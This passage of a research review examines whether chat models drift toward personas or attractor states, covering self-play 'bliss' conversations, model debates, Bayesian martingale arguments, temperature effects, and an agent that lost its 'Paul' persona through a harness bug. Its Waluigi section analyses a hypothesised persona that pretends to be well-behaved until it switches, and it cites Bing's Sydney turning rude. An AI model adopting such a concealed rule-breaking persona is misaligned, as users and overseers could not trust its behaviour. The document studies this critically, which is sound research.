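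A Bayesian can reply that the model gave this ending a high probability from the first line, in which case its frequency does not show that the probability moved on average. The most extreme transcripts are harder to explain as inference about an author. In one, a spiral emoji appeared 2,725 times, and it is hard to think of a character in the training data who writes like that. Once a page of spirals is in the context, more spirals may be the safest prediction whoever is writing, but that would be a pull towards repetition and would have little to do with personas.

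The bliss state also depended on a rule that kept the conversation going. When Anthropic let the copies end their exchange, they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but had not reached bliss. Letting them stop changed the update rule, and the conversations ended at an absorbing state before they had drifted far.

Later models' conversations end differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The bliss state appeared in 32% of those with Claude Opus 4.1 and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of their inability to end. If there is a pull, it therefore comes from the trained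 weights, and no version of the attractor account predicted how the next model's conversations would end. Anthropic is unsure whether to regard these habits as personalities or as "trained stylistic tendencies".

### Where debates between models end

In Ko and Geiping's debates, two agents discussed one of 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms or the death penalty, for 20 turns. The researchers told one agent that it believed in the case for and the other that it believed in the case against, and started both from the same neutral opening. Software converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers subtracted each topic's average from these numbers so that debates about zoos wouldn't cluster merely because they mentioned animals. They took the final reply as the endpoint.

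Ko and Geiping measured how far apart the models' self-play regions were. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of its own endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

| Model | Separation score | Spread at the end ÷ spread at the start | Pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
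| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns, self-play only) | 1.84 | 2.59 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance from a model's endpoints to any other set of points always includes the model's own spread, which alone adds 1 to the score. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models in the table score less than that. For each of the four, the nearest rival is Gemini Flash, whose tightly bunched endpoints are closer to the centre of the other model's region than that model's own endpoints typically are. Regions this close in 384 dimensions can still be distinct, but the scores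 don't show that they are.

A better measure is the silhouette, which compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a two-dimensional map of the endpoints, grouping by model scored 0.07 and grouping by topic scored −0.03. The score for models was well above what random labels produced, so knowing the model helps predict where a debate will end, but the models' regions overlap far more than separate basins would.

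The models still separated in the same way when Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with a neutral "discussant", so the endpoints are not an accident of the debate format. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in comparable regions. However, for five of the eight models, conversations on different topics were further apart at the end than after the first turn. An attractor can be a broad region, but conversations that start outside it should draw together as they enter it. Only Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 showed that contraction.

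They then paired different models and measured how far each was pulled toward its partner. A pull of 0 means the model's final reply lies where it would have ended in self-play, and 1 means it lies level with its partner's self-play endpoint. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, though it faced only one partner, GPT-4o mini. Across 17 pairs, the two models' endpoints were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. The pairs ranged from the two small GPT models, whose gap shrank by 68%, to Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, whose gap grew slightly.

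The influence was often lopsided. Claude Haiku pulled Nemotron towards itself more strongly than Nemotron pulled Haiku, by a difference of 0.54 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64). Haiku's advantages over GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash were similar. Its advantage over Qwen 3.5 was only 0.04, and the interval included zero.

Some of the movement in these figures isn't attraction. A second self-play debate on the same topic would not end exactly where the first did, and because the measure starts from the first endpoint, this chance difference alone tends to register as a positive pull. Two agents in one conversation will also sound alike because they are discussing the same point. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the movement, because Gemini Flash had the most consistent endpoints of any model and still moved more than halfway towards its partners.

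### Attraction or habit

A simpler interpretation of the debates is that each model has a habitual style, which the shared opening hides until its influence fades. If so, the model would write in that style after any long conversation, and its own earlier replies would not contribute to the effect.

Claude Haiku fits this reading well. It tended to comment on the conversation itself in two different set-ups, so a loop isn't needed to explain the habit. In self-play, it did this far more than other models, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Haiku 4.5 also stood out for this in Anthropic's open-ended conversations, where the conversation itself was the main topic in half of its runs.

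Other results fit a fixed style less well. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation, so the text in context was changing how they wrote. Across all the debates, agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the closing turns, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. Agents instructed to oppose each other ended up mostly agreeing. Some of this change may have occurred because the instructions lost influence as the transcript grew, but a fixed style would not produce it.

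However, both accounts expect sensitivity to context. A Bayesian would also expect Haiku's partners to change, since Haiku's replies are evidence about what kind of conversation this is. Only the attractor account, in its strict form, requires a settled conversation to return after a push, and the design did not test that because the push in a mixed pair lasts all 20 turns. A direct test would let two copies of Gemini Flash settle, replace one with Claude Haiku for five turns, bring the original model back, and then compare the replies with those from undisturbed runs.

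### Recovery between the layers of a network

One experiment did disturb a system and watch it recover, but it did so inside the network. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B as steps in time. As the model processes a token, its residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers that changes from layer to layer, tracing a path. They recorded the path for the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and found the two directions that captured the most variation over many texts. Then they replaced the stream at a chosen layer with points from a grid along those two directions and followed it through the next six layers.

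After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to move back towards its undisturbed path. After a displacement at layer 0 it often ended up far from that path, and it recovered even less after one at layer 31. Layer 31 is the last, so the network had almost no processing left to correct the displacement.

Fernando and Guitchounts call the middle-layer behaviour self-correcting, "akin to a pseudo-attractor", but acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes than to such an abrupt shift in the stream. A path might also seem to recover simply because activations grow from layer to layer, so a displacement of constant size becomes smaller relative to the rest of the stream, even if nothing reduces it.

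Even a full recovery would be weak evidence about personas, because passing activations through layers is a different process from continuing a conversation over turns. Between layers, the state is a list of activations, each step uses different weights, and the process ends with a prediction for one token. In a conversation, the state is the transcript, and the same model processes it again at each turn.

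If a user inserts a line in which the sea captain calmly discusses his training data, a network that corrects every internal disturbance will still process that line accurately, and the line will remain in the context at the next turn. Accurate processing might make the model more likely to abandon the captain, since the line is evidence against him. A network with no internal correction, on the other hand, could return to the captain within two replies because the other twenty replies are still in the context. Researchers can use activations to follow a persona over a conversation, as *The Assistant Axis* did, but they have to compare the same layer from one turn to the next. To test for return, they also have to disturb the conversation and let it continue.

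## Whether a model's own output pulls it towards a persona

Researchers can also look for a pull without disturbing a conversation, by letting a model continue its own text and checking whether it drifts towards some persona on average over many runs. A pull should produce such a drift, while the strict Bayesian account predicts none on average. The two accounts are otherwise more similar than their names suggest.

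### A Bayesian predictor in the generation loop

A perfect Bayesian predictor that conditions on its own sampled replies is itself a dynamical system. Its state is the posterior over personas, which changes with each reply. If each persona's replies are independent of one another, the next step depends only on this posterior.

Certainty is an absorbing state of this system, because once the captain's probability reaches 100%, every rival's is zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Conversations also tend to end up near certainty, since most replies provide some evidence about who is writing. So a Bayesian and a defender of attractors both expect a long conversation to settle into one persona and stay there, but they disagree about how it gets there.

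Suppose persona A is always polite, persona B is rude in 20% of its turns, and B has a prior of 10%. The next turn is polite with a probability of 98%, which is 90% from A plus 8% from B (80% of 10%). A polite turn lowers B's probability to 8/98, or about 8.16%. A rude turn has a probability of 2% and raises B's probability to 100%, because A is never rude. B's expected probability after the turn is therefore 0.98 × 8.16% + 0.02 × 100% = 10%, the same as its prior.

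The numbers don't have to be these. For any persona k, context x and possible reply w:

Σ_w P(w | x) · P(k | x, w) = Σ_w P(k, w | x) = P(k | x)

The left-hand side is the average posterior probability of persona k after the model has read its own reply. Each term is the probability that k is writing and produces that reply, so adding the terms over all replies gives the probability that k is writing. The posterior is therefore a martingale, which means that the model's own output does not raise or lower it on average.

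Individual runs still move a long way:

| Turns | Runs with no rude turn so far | Probability of B in those runs | Average probability of B over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 98% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 20 | 90.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

After 20 turns, the probability of one persona or the other is close to 1 in nearly every run. In the polite runs, the probability of A rises turn after turn, so looking only at them and leaving out the runs that turned rude could give the false impression of a pull towards A.

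The example also yields a prediction that researchers can test without access to the posterior. The chance of a rude turn is 2% at the first turn and, averaged over all runs, still 2% at the fiftieth. If a trait such as rudeness becomes steadily more common as a model talks to itself, the model can't be a Bayesian predictor with one fixed persona per conversation and independent turns. The spiritual bliss state doesn't fit this prediction, since it was absent at the start of conversations and common late in them. A Bayesian predictor that allows personas to change during a text could still account for it.

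The result applies only to text that the model samples from its own probabilities. A user can move the average in either direction by repeatedly writing text the model assigns low probability, and a researcher can do so by inserting lines for the captain.

### The Waluigi conjecture

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, from March 2023, Nardo argued that a model's own output pulls it towards the wrong persona. Luigi is a hero of Nintendo's Mario games and Waluigi is his villainous counterpart. Nardo uses "luigi" for the well-behaved character that a developer asks for and "waluigi" for its opposite, which may pretend to be well-behaved for a time.

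Suppose a prompt establishes that a chatbot named Bob hates croissants. Bob may be sincere, or he may secretly love croissants and be pretending. If he ever says he loves them, that rules out the sincere Bob for good. Nothing he says against croissants can rule out the pretender, or "waluigi", because a pretender would say it too. Nardo concluded that every token carries some risk of a one-way switch to the waluigi, so a long enough conversation will end with it. Nardo's essay therefore calls waluigis "attractor states".

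The worked example has the same asymmetry, with A as the luigi and B as the waluigi. Each polite turn provides 0.32 bits of evidence for A (the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.8), while one rude turn provides infinite evidence for B. Nardo links this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence text from one persona provides, on average, against another. Its value depends on which of the two is writing. The posterior still has no average drift, because the rare but decisive evidence for B balances the frequent but weak evidence for A.

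A commenter on the essay made this point with two computer programs. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. A Bayesian predictor starts with even odds between them and samples each digit from the mixture. A single 1 would make it certain that the random program is running, whereas each 0 only makes that program less likely. The first digit has a 75% chance of being 0. If it is, the chance for the second is 83%, and if that is also 0, the chance for the third is 90%. The probability of an unbroken run of n zeros is ½ + ½ × (½)ⁿ, which levels off at 50%. Half of all runs therefore stay at 0 for ever, the same proportion as if one program had been picked at random at the start and used throughout. Nardo treats the risk of a switch as constant, but it falls with each token that passes without one.

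Other commenters tried to defend the conjecture by noting that a model can read only a limited amount of text. If the two-program predictor can see only the last ten digits, the random program's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025. The risk of a 1 therefore stops shrinking, and a 1 must eventually appear. One commenter added the assumption that a waluigi, once exposed, has no reason to go back to acting politely, which would make the switch permanent.

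That assumption matters more than the limited memory. Suppose the model in the polite-and-rude example has only the last ten turns in view, and B is still polite 80% of the time. During a long polite stretch, B's probability can't fall below 1.2%, so a rude turn comes up about once in 424 turns. That raises B's probability to 100%, and the model writes as B until ten polite turns in a row have pushed the last rude one out of view, which takes 42 turns on average. It then goes back to writing mostly as A. In the long run, B's probability is 100% for about 9% of turns, close to B's prior of 10%. A longer memory makes switches much rarer. With 50 turns in view, a rude turn interrupts a polite stretch only about once in three million turns.

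Nardo accepted much of this criticism in the comments, agreeing that the switch isn't inevitable and that "attractor" might be the wrong word for a state that a chatbot can enter suddenly and then doesn't leave. Nardo also conceded that waluigis are only approximately absorbing, and that other states are too, such as repeating one word endlessly, so a luigi could end up in one of those instead.

The essay's other arguments concern how likely a waluigi is at the start of a conversation. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people on the forum discuss them, so a list of rules for a chatbot may suggest a character who breaks them. Describing a character in detail also makes the opposite character easy to specify, since most of the description stays the same. Both arguments could be right, but they only support a higher prior for B. If that prior were 40%, 40% of long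 conversations would end with B, and the average probability of B across conversations would stay at 40% throughout.

Nardo also cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, turned rude and never became polite again. A Bayesian predictor would do the same without any pull if A is never rude, because one rude turn would raise the probability of B to 100%. If A is rude in just 1% of turns, one rude turn raises that probability from 10% to 69%, and fourteen polite turns bring it back to 10%. Evidence of a pull would have to come from how often conversations turn rude, which a collection of bad conversations doesn't show.

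### How the sampling temperature creates a pull

B's average probability stays at 10% only if polite and rude turns are sampled at their original probabilities, 0.98 and 0.02. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.9604 and 0.0004, so after rescaling, a rude turn has a probability of 0.04%. A polite turn still lowers B's probability to 8.16%, and rude turns are now too rare to offset this, so the average falls to 8.2% in one turn. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which makes rude turns more likely and raises the average.

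| Temperature | Chance of a rude turn | Average probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 19.6% |

At the lower temperature, the effect builds up over a conversation. About 0.12% of conversations include a rude turn, compared with 10% at a temperature of 1. This pull works against the waluigi persona by suppressing the rare rude turns that would reveal it.

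The model's inference is the same at every temperature. At 0.5, however, it interprets its own turns as if the software had sampled them at 1, and so counts each polite turn as better evidence of a polite character than it is. (Real software applies the temperature to each token, so the effect on a whole turn would differ from this example, which treats a turn as a single draw.)

When each persona has its own typical wording, low-temperature sampling can produce two basins of attraction, one for each persona. Suppose a captain opens 70% of his replies with "Aye" and the rest with "Yes", while a clerk does the reverse. If the model's posterior for the captain is 60%, "Aye" has a probability of 54%, which a temperature of 0.5 raises to 58%. After one reply, the posterior averages 61.5%. A posterior that starts at 40% falls to an average of 38.5%, and one that starts at exactly 50% still averages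 50%. A few "Yes" replies can lower a high posterior for the captain, but if it stays above 50%, later replies move it back towards 100% on average.

A flawless Bayesian predictor with an ordinary sampling setting has two attractors and a boundary between them, so the attractor account doesn't require a model that reasons badly. A self-play experiment at a low temperature therefore can't show that a pull comes from the weights. Researchers would have to repeat it at a temperature of 1 and see whether the drift remained.

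### What post-training changes

Post-training might produce the same pull at a temperature of 1. Suppose it cuts the chance of a rude first turn in the example from 2% to 0.1%. It could do this by lowering B's prior from 10% to 0.5%. The model would still be a Bayesian predictor, and B's average probability would stay at 0.5% however long the conversation ran. Training could instead suppress rude turns in what the model writes without changing what it infers from them. B would then still start at 10%, and a polite first turn would still lower it to 8.2%, but rude turns would be too rare to offset this, so B's average probability would fall to 8.3%.

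A single reply can't distinguish these cases, because a rude reply is equally rare in both. Over a longer conversation, the average chance of a rude reply stays at 0.1% in one case and declines in the other. Pre-training keeps a model's output consistent with its inferences, because the same probabilities are used to predict human text and to sample the output, but nothing in the post-training reward preserves this consistency.

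In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how models respond to their own text before and after post-training. They measured entropy, which is how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats (the unit they use) when two tokens have half each. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B continued 20 passages of web text at several temperatures. As the text went on, its entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high temperature. These results are much as the temperature example would predict, and they suggest that a base model's own output has little tendency to raise or lower its entropy when sampled at temperature 1.

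They then tested how one token changes the model's certainty about the next. For a fixed context, they appended tokens of varying probability and measured the entropy each time. Write S for the surprise of the appended token (minus the logarithm of its probability), H for the entropy before it and H′ for the entropy after it. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

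When a model samples its own tokens at a temperature of 1, the average surprise S equals the entropy H, so a token with S = H is as surprising as expected. After such a token, the entropy changes by the fraction β. The slope a was similar in all conditions. β was close to zero for the base model, and for the post-trained model given web text without the chat format. For the post-trained model with the chat format, β was strongly negative, so its predictions became more certain even after a token that was no more predictable than expected.

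This could start a self-reinforcing loop. G. and Lindsey suggest, only as a possibility, that post-training makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, which fills the context with unsurprising tokens and makes the model more confident still. There are also two reasons to be careful with β. First, the chat measurements came from the very start of a reply, where the first word determines a lot about what follows, while the web measurements came from running text. Second, a Bayesian predictor's entropy should fall somewhat, on average, as it learns more about the author. Falling entropy is therefore compatible with a martingale posterior, and β can't show that the average persona has moved.

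The same study also found that a model's entropy depends on where the text came from. Five chat models each read answers to the same 20 questions, written by themselves and by the other four. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, entropy hardly differed between its chat version's answers and those of other models. In a large post-trained model, the text's probability appears to indicate its origin, and the model responds with more confidence to text it would have written itself. This complicates the simplest picture of the generation loop, in which a sampled word has the same influence as a word someone typed.

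The effect also appeared with personas other than the default assistant. G. and Lindsey told all five models to act as a pirate, and then as a scientist, and each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They also had Llama 3.1 70B write under eight personas and read each text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. A persona's own text makes the model more certain about how to continue in that persona. This certainty would help a persona persist, but the experiment fixed the persona with a system prompt and did not measure whether one persona grew stronger relative to another over successive replies.

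### Tests on coins, patients and quiz questions

Several groups have tested the martingale property directly, using data much simpler than conversation. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, began with data whose order carries no information, such as patients in a drug trial. If a model has seen 50 patients, its forecast for patient 51 should equal its average forecast for patient 100 after it has made up patients 51 to 99. The invented patients contain no new information. If they shift the average forecast, the model has learned from data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

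They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models a series of coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, or short patient records in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%, and had the models continue the series. One statistic measured whether the average of the generated values stayed the same along the series. Another measured whether each value was related to the next one in the same way as to later ones. This would not hold if a model tended to copy what it had just written. For both statistics, the researchers calculated the range that a true Bayesian model would produce and looked for results outside it.

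With 50 observed coin tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 generated tosses, the models departed from it more often. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly in the main comparison, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed on the patient records. A third statistic measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses. The larger version of GPT-3 and Mistral came close to the Bayesian rate, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were slower. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

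These results contradict the strict version of the Bayesian account, at least for those models and tasks. They give only limited support to attractors, because a failed martingale test shows that the average moved, but not whether anything was pulling it. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model has a small chance p of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong within m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1%, that chance is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Such accumulated errors could explain a drift that appears only in long series. Falck and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the larger GPT-3. This fits the concern that post-training separates what a model writes from what it infers.

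Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave models the results of biased coin flips and found that the models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires. The models' errors came mainly from a poor prior. This is compatible with the earlier failures, because a model can learn correctly from flips that someone else supplies and still drift when it generates the flips itself. A persona established by a user's examples may differ in the same way from one that a model builds up from its own output.

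Networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction come closer to satisfying the martingale property when their outputs are fed back in. *Position* (2025), a paper on such prior-fitted networks, reports a small violation over the first few generated values, when the predictions became slightly too narrow, but says they were stable after that. Baker and colleagues relied on the martingale property to recover a network's prior from the coin tosses it generated. Their method could work only if feeding the tosses back in left the prior roughly intact, because a pull towards heads or tails would have distorted the final proportions.

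*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to normal use. The chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all the previous answers in the context. Because the only possible answers were a few letters, the researchers could read the exact probability of each one at every step, without estimating it from samples. In the paper's main example, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then levelled off. When the context already contained five answers that the model had given independently, most of the early drift disappeared.

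Kim and colleagues compare the early drift to a warm-up period. They suggest that the model uses its first few answers to estimate its own uncertainty. If it has answered C, A, C and C, for example, it can base its next answer on those proportions. On this reading, the loop moves the model's forecast only until the forecast becomes stable. They note that stable averages are necessary for a martingale but not sufficient.

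The unusual prompt may have caused part of the drift. It asked for a list of repeated answers and showed a made-up list of letters as an example of the format. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's repeated answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once in the normal way. With five independent answers in the context, accuracy returned to 78%. The early movement could therefore be the model recovering from a confusing prompt, with little influence from its own output.

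These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, even though one group saw drift in long series and the other saw it at the start. The coin series began with 50 observed tosses, so the models had passed any warm-up period before they generated anything. Both results are consistent with a short unstable phase, then a stable one, then a slow accumulation of errors, though no experiment has followed one model through all three.

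None of these tests used personas. The closest is G. and Lindsey's work with pirates and scientists, but it measured certainty about the next token and did not test the martingale property. A coin toss can only be heads or tails, whereas a reply in the captain's voice can affect the next one through its vocabulary, its subject and the story it has started. This difference may be important in conversation.

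*Martingale Score* (2025) offers a measure for reasoning models that researchers could adapt. It tests whether the change in a model's belief is predictable from the belief it started with. A Bayesian's changes shouldn't be, so a line fitted to the changes against the starting beliefs should have a slope of zero. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to grow stronger and weak ones weaker, as in the two-basin example with the captain and the clerk. The slope wouldn't reveal a drift towards one persona that was the same size from every starting point, because that would shift the whole line without tilting it.

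Researchers could apply this to personas by starting many conversations from transcripts that mix two voices in different proportions, letting the model continue alone, and recording the share of replies in each voice at every turn. If a base model behaves like a Bayesian predictor with a fixed persona, then at a temperature of 1 the average share of each voice should stay constant across turns for each starting mix. If its chat version drifted towards one voice under the same conditions, post-training would probably be the cause.

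## Why models return to the default assistant

When a chat model drops a character, it often returns to the default assistant, even if nobody has asked for it. One Bayesian explanation is that post-training gave the assistant such a high prior probability that it becomes the most probable persona again as soon as the evidence for the character weakens. An attractor explanation is that the assistant sits at the bottom of a wide basin. These may be two descriptions of the same effect of training, so it helps to work out where their predictions differ.

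### How a prior differs from a pull

A prior shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every context. Suppose post-training multiplies the odds of the assistant over a sea captain by 99. If the text favours neither, the assistant's probability rises from 50% to 99%. If the text favours the captain by 99 to 1, it rises from 1% to 50%, and if by 9,801 to 1, from 0.01% to 1%. The same factor can therefore change the replies a lot or very little. A prior also doesn't change the odds as the conversation continues, so they stay the same if both personas would be equally likely to write the new text.

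Within its basin, an attractor pulls the conversation back toward the default assistant, and the pull is stronger the further the conversation has strayed. Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how strongly the replies express the captain persona, and each turn reduces any score below 0.7 by a fifth. A score of 0.6 drops by 0.12 on the next turn, and a score of 0.3 drops by 0.06. A conversation at 0.8 is outside the basin and doesn't return to the default.

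The difference narrows if a model gives old text less weight than new text. Let L be the log-odds in the assistant's favour, L₀ their prior value, e the evidence from the latest exchange, and λ the fraction of its weight that older evidence keeps from one turn to the next. Then:

Lₜ₊₁ − L₀ = λ · (Lₜ − L₀) + eₜ₊₁

Suppose the prior is +6 bits, λ is 0.8, and a long scene with the captain has pushed the log-odds to −4, 10 bits below the prior. If the next exchanges are neutral, the gap shrinks to 8 bits, then 6.4, then 5.1, and after the third exchange the assistant is again the more probable persona. The pull back toward the prior grows with distance, so it is a restoring force, even though the formula contains only a prior and forgetting. A Bayesian predictor should forget in roughly this way if characters can change partway through a text. A neutral conversation always returns to the assistant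 eventually, because the formula has no boundary beyond which a second basin would keep it with the captain.

One experiment suggests that at least part of the default is a prior. Marks and colleagues cite Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had never trained on examples of Pangolin doing so. This fits a prior, which any information about a character can shift, including a plain statement. A habit that grows as a model reads its own replies would have needed some German replies to start from.

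### The agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, which ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also denied having direct access to Discord, the chat service its user was messaging it on. It went back to talking as Paul when the user contradicted it. Before the greeting, the agent had received a series of "heartbeats", automated messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the cause in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

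The first hypothesis was that each machine-like exchange displaced Paul a little further. Tests contradicted this. With the persona in the system prompt throughout, none of 46 probes produced a failure, even when Fraile Navarro replayed the original conversation word for word. The source code then showed that the harness, the software that connects the agent to the model, supplied the persona when it started a session but failed to do so when it resumed one. In a logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn. This left the model with no instruction to be Paul, although the 21 messages of conversation history still showed him talking.

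Fraile Navarro used the fault as an experimental switch. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats followed by a human greeting, and the harness supplied the persona either on every turn or only on the first. A session failed if the agent answered the human with the heartbeat's acknowledgement code, did not recognise the channel, or treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions with the persona on every turn failed. Without it, 37 of 40 did:

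| Heartbeats | Any failure | Paul treated as someone else | Reply was only the acknowledgement code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

If Paul failed only after the effects of many heartbeats accumulated, failures would be rare after one heartbeat and common after fifteen. The results rule that out, but they don't rule out accumulation, because one heartbeat may already be enough. Ten failures in ten sessions are compatible with any true rate from about 72% to 100%. This experiment could easily miss a rise from 72% to 99.9%, which would multiply the odds of failure nearly four hundred times. The middle column is below its ceiling and shows no steady rise either, though ten sessions per row are too few to rule out a moderate one. Bayesian updating would also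 predict a flat curve, because heartbeats that nearly repeat earlier ones add little evidence.

Removing the persona from the system prompt wasn't enough to make the agent stop speaking as Paul. In 20 sessions where a human exchange rich in details of the persona replaced the heartbeats, the agent never treated Paul as someone else. Restoring the prompt in time for the greeting prevented that failure in all 10 sessions tested. In five further sessions, the agent spoke of Paul in the third person after the prompt was removed, then spoke as Paul again after it was restored.

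These results fit the addition of log-odds well. The evidence for Paul from either the prompt or the human exchange is enough to outweigh the prior for the assistant, while a heartbeat provides very little evidence. Fraile Navarro points out that the two kinds of exchange differed in content as well as in sender, so automation itself may have had no effect. But attractor dynamics can also explain these results if the system prompt, which the model reads on every turn, changes the map. Paul would then have a wide basin with the prompt and a narrow one or none without it.

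The experiments also don't establish how much of the return to Claude comes from training. After the persona disappeared, 27,000 characters of the harness's instructions remained in the system prompt, and they may have favoured a generic assistant. Sessions with an empty system prompt would separate the effect of training from the effect of those instructions. The experiments covered only one model in one kind of harness.

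### Representing a persona and enacting it

Paul's history was in the context the whole time, so the model had the information it needed to continue as him. Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes representing a persona (having information about it available) from enacting it (using "I" as that persona). A conversation can look normal while the model represents one persona and enacts another.

In the original incident, the user's contradiction seemed to bring Paul back. In the experiment, the same contradiction restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. One agent dismissed it as part of a conversation between the user and Paul, "not for me". The apparent recoveries were mostly superficial. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona in their prompt.

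Those last figures depend on a scoring rule that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed about replies that mention both names. Under the revised rule, a reply that gives the name "Paul" with Opus 4.5 "under the hood" counts as Paul, while a reply written as Claude that calls "Paul" the bot's name counts as Claude. The contrast also appears under the original rule, at 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

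Another follow-up removed the name "Paul" from the greeting. All ten agents then chatted normally and none treated Paul as someone else, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked. The name had only exposed a change that had already happened. Whether a persona appears to return can therefore depend on the measure used. Judged by tone, the 18 recovered agents would all have counted as Paul, but 17 of them would have counted as Claude based on what they claimed about themselves.

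The opposite mismatch seems to occur in role-play. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, as it answered in its default voice, played one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Some features make other speakers behave like the assistant, for example by offering help. On average, these features were active in 82% of samples in the default voice and 57% in role-play, but none was active in more than 2.2% of story samples.

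Part of that gap may arise because an emotional user was addressing the model in the first two settings, whereas the story prompts had no one to comfort or help. A feature for Gemma's identity as a Google language model is better evidence that the assistant remains active during a role, because comforting a user doesn't require it. This feature was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona, and almost never in stories. If the assistant does remain active, dropping the role is a smaller change than switching to an unrelated character, and a model could do it easily without an attractor pulling it back.

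Danilov and colleagues also found two features that distinguish immersed writing from the assistant's usual detached style. When they suppressed both during role-play, the model tended to write like an assistant trying to portray the character. One of these features was active in 4.3% of samples in the default voice and up to 23% when the user expressed stress. A Llama model drifted into the immersed state over several turns, while Gemma entered it at once.

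### Distance from the assistant inside the network

*The Assistant Axis* gives a way to measure how far a model is from its default persona. The researchers prompted three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play different roles, and averaged each model's activations over its replies for each role. They then found the directions along which these averages varied most. Along the first direction, the default assistant was at the edge of the range, close to roles such as consultant and reviewer and far from ghosts and bards. Along the next nine, it was nearer the middle. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over roles the model fully played.

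The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers added the chat version's axis to the activations of base models and had them complete "My job is to", the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. Post-training may therefore have made one group of existing personas much more probable, as the persona selection model proposes, and taught the model to say it is an AI when it adopts them.

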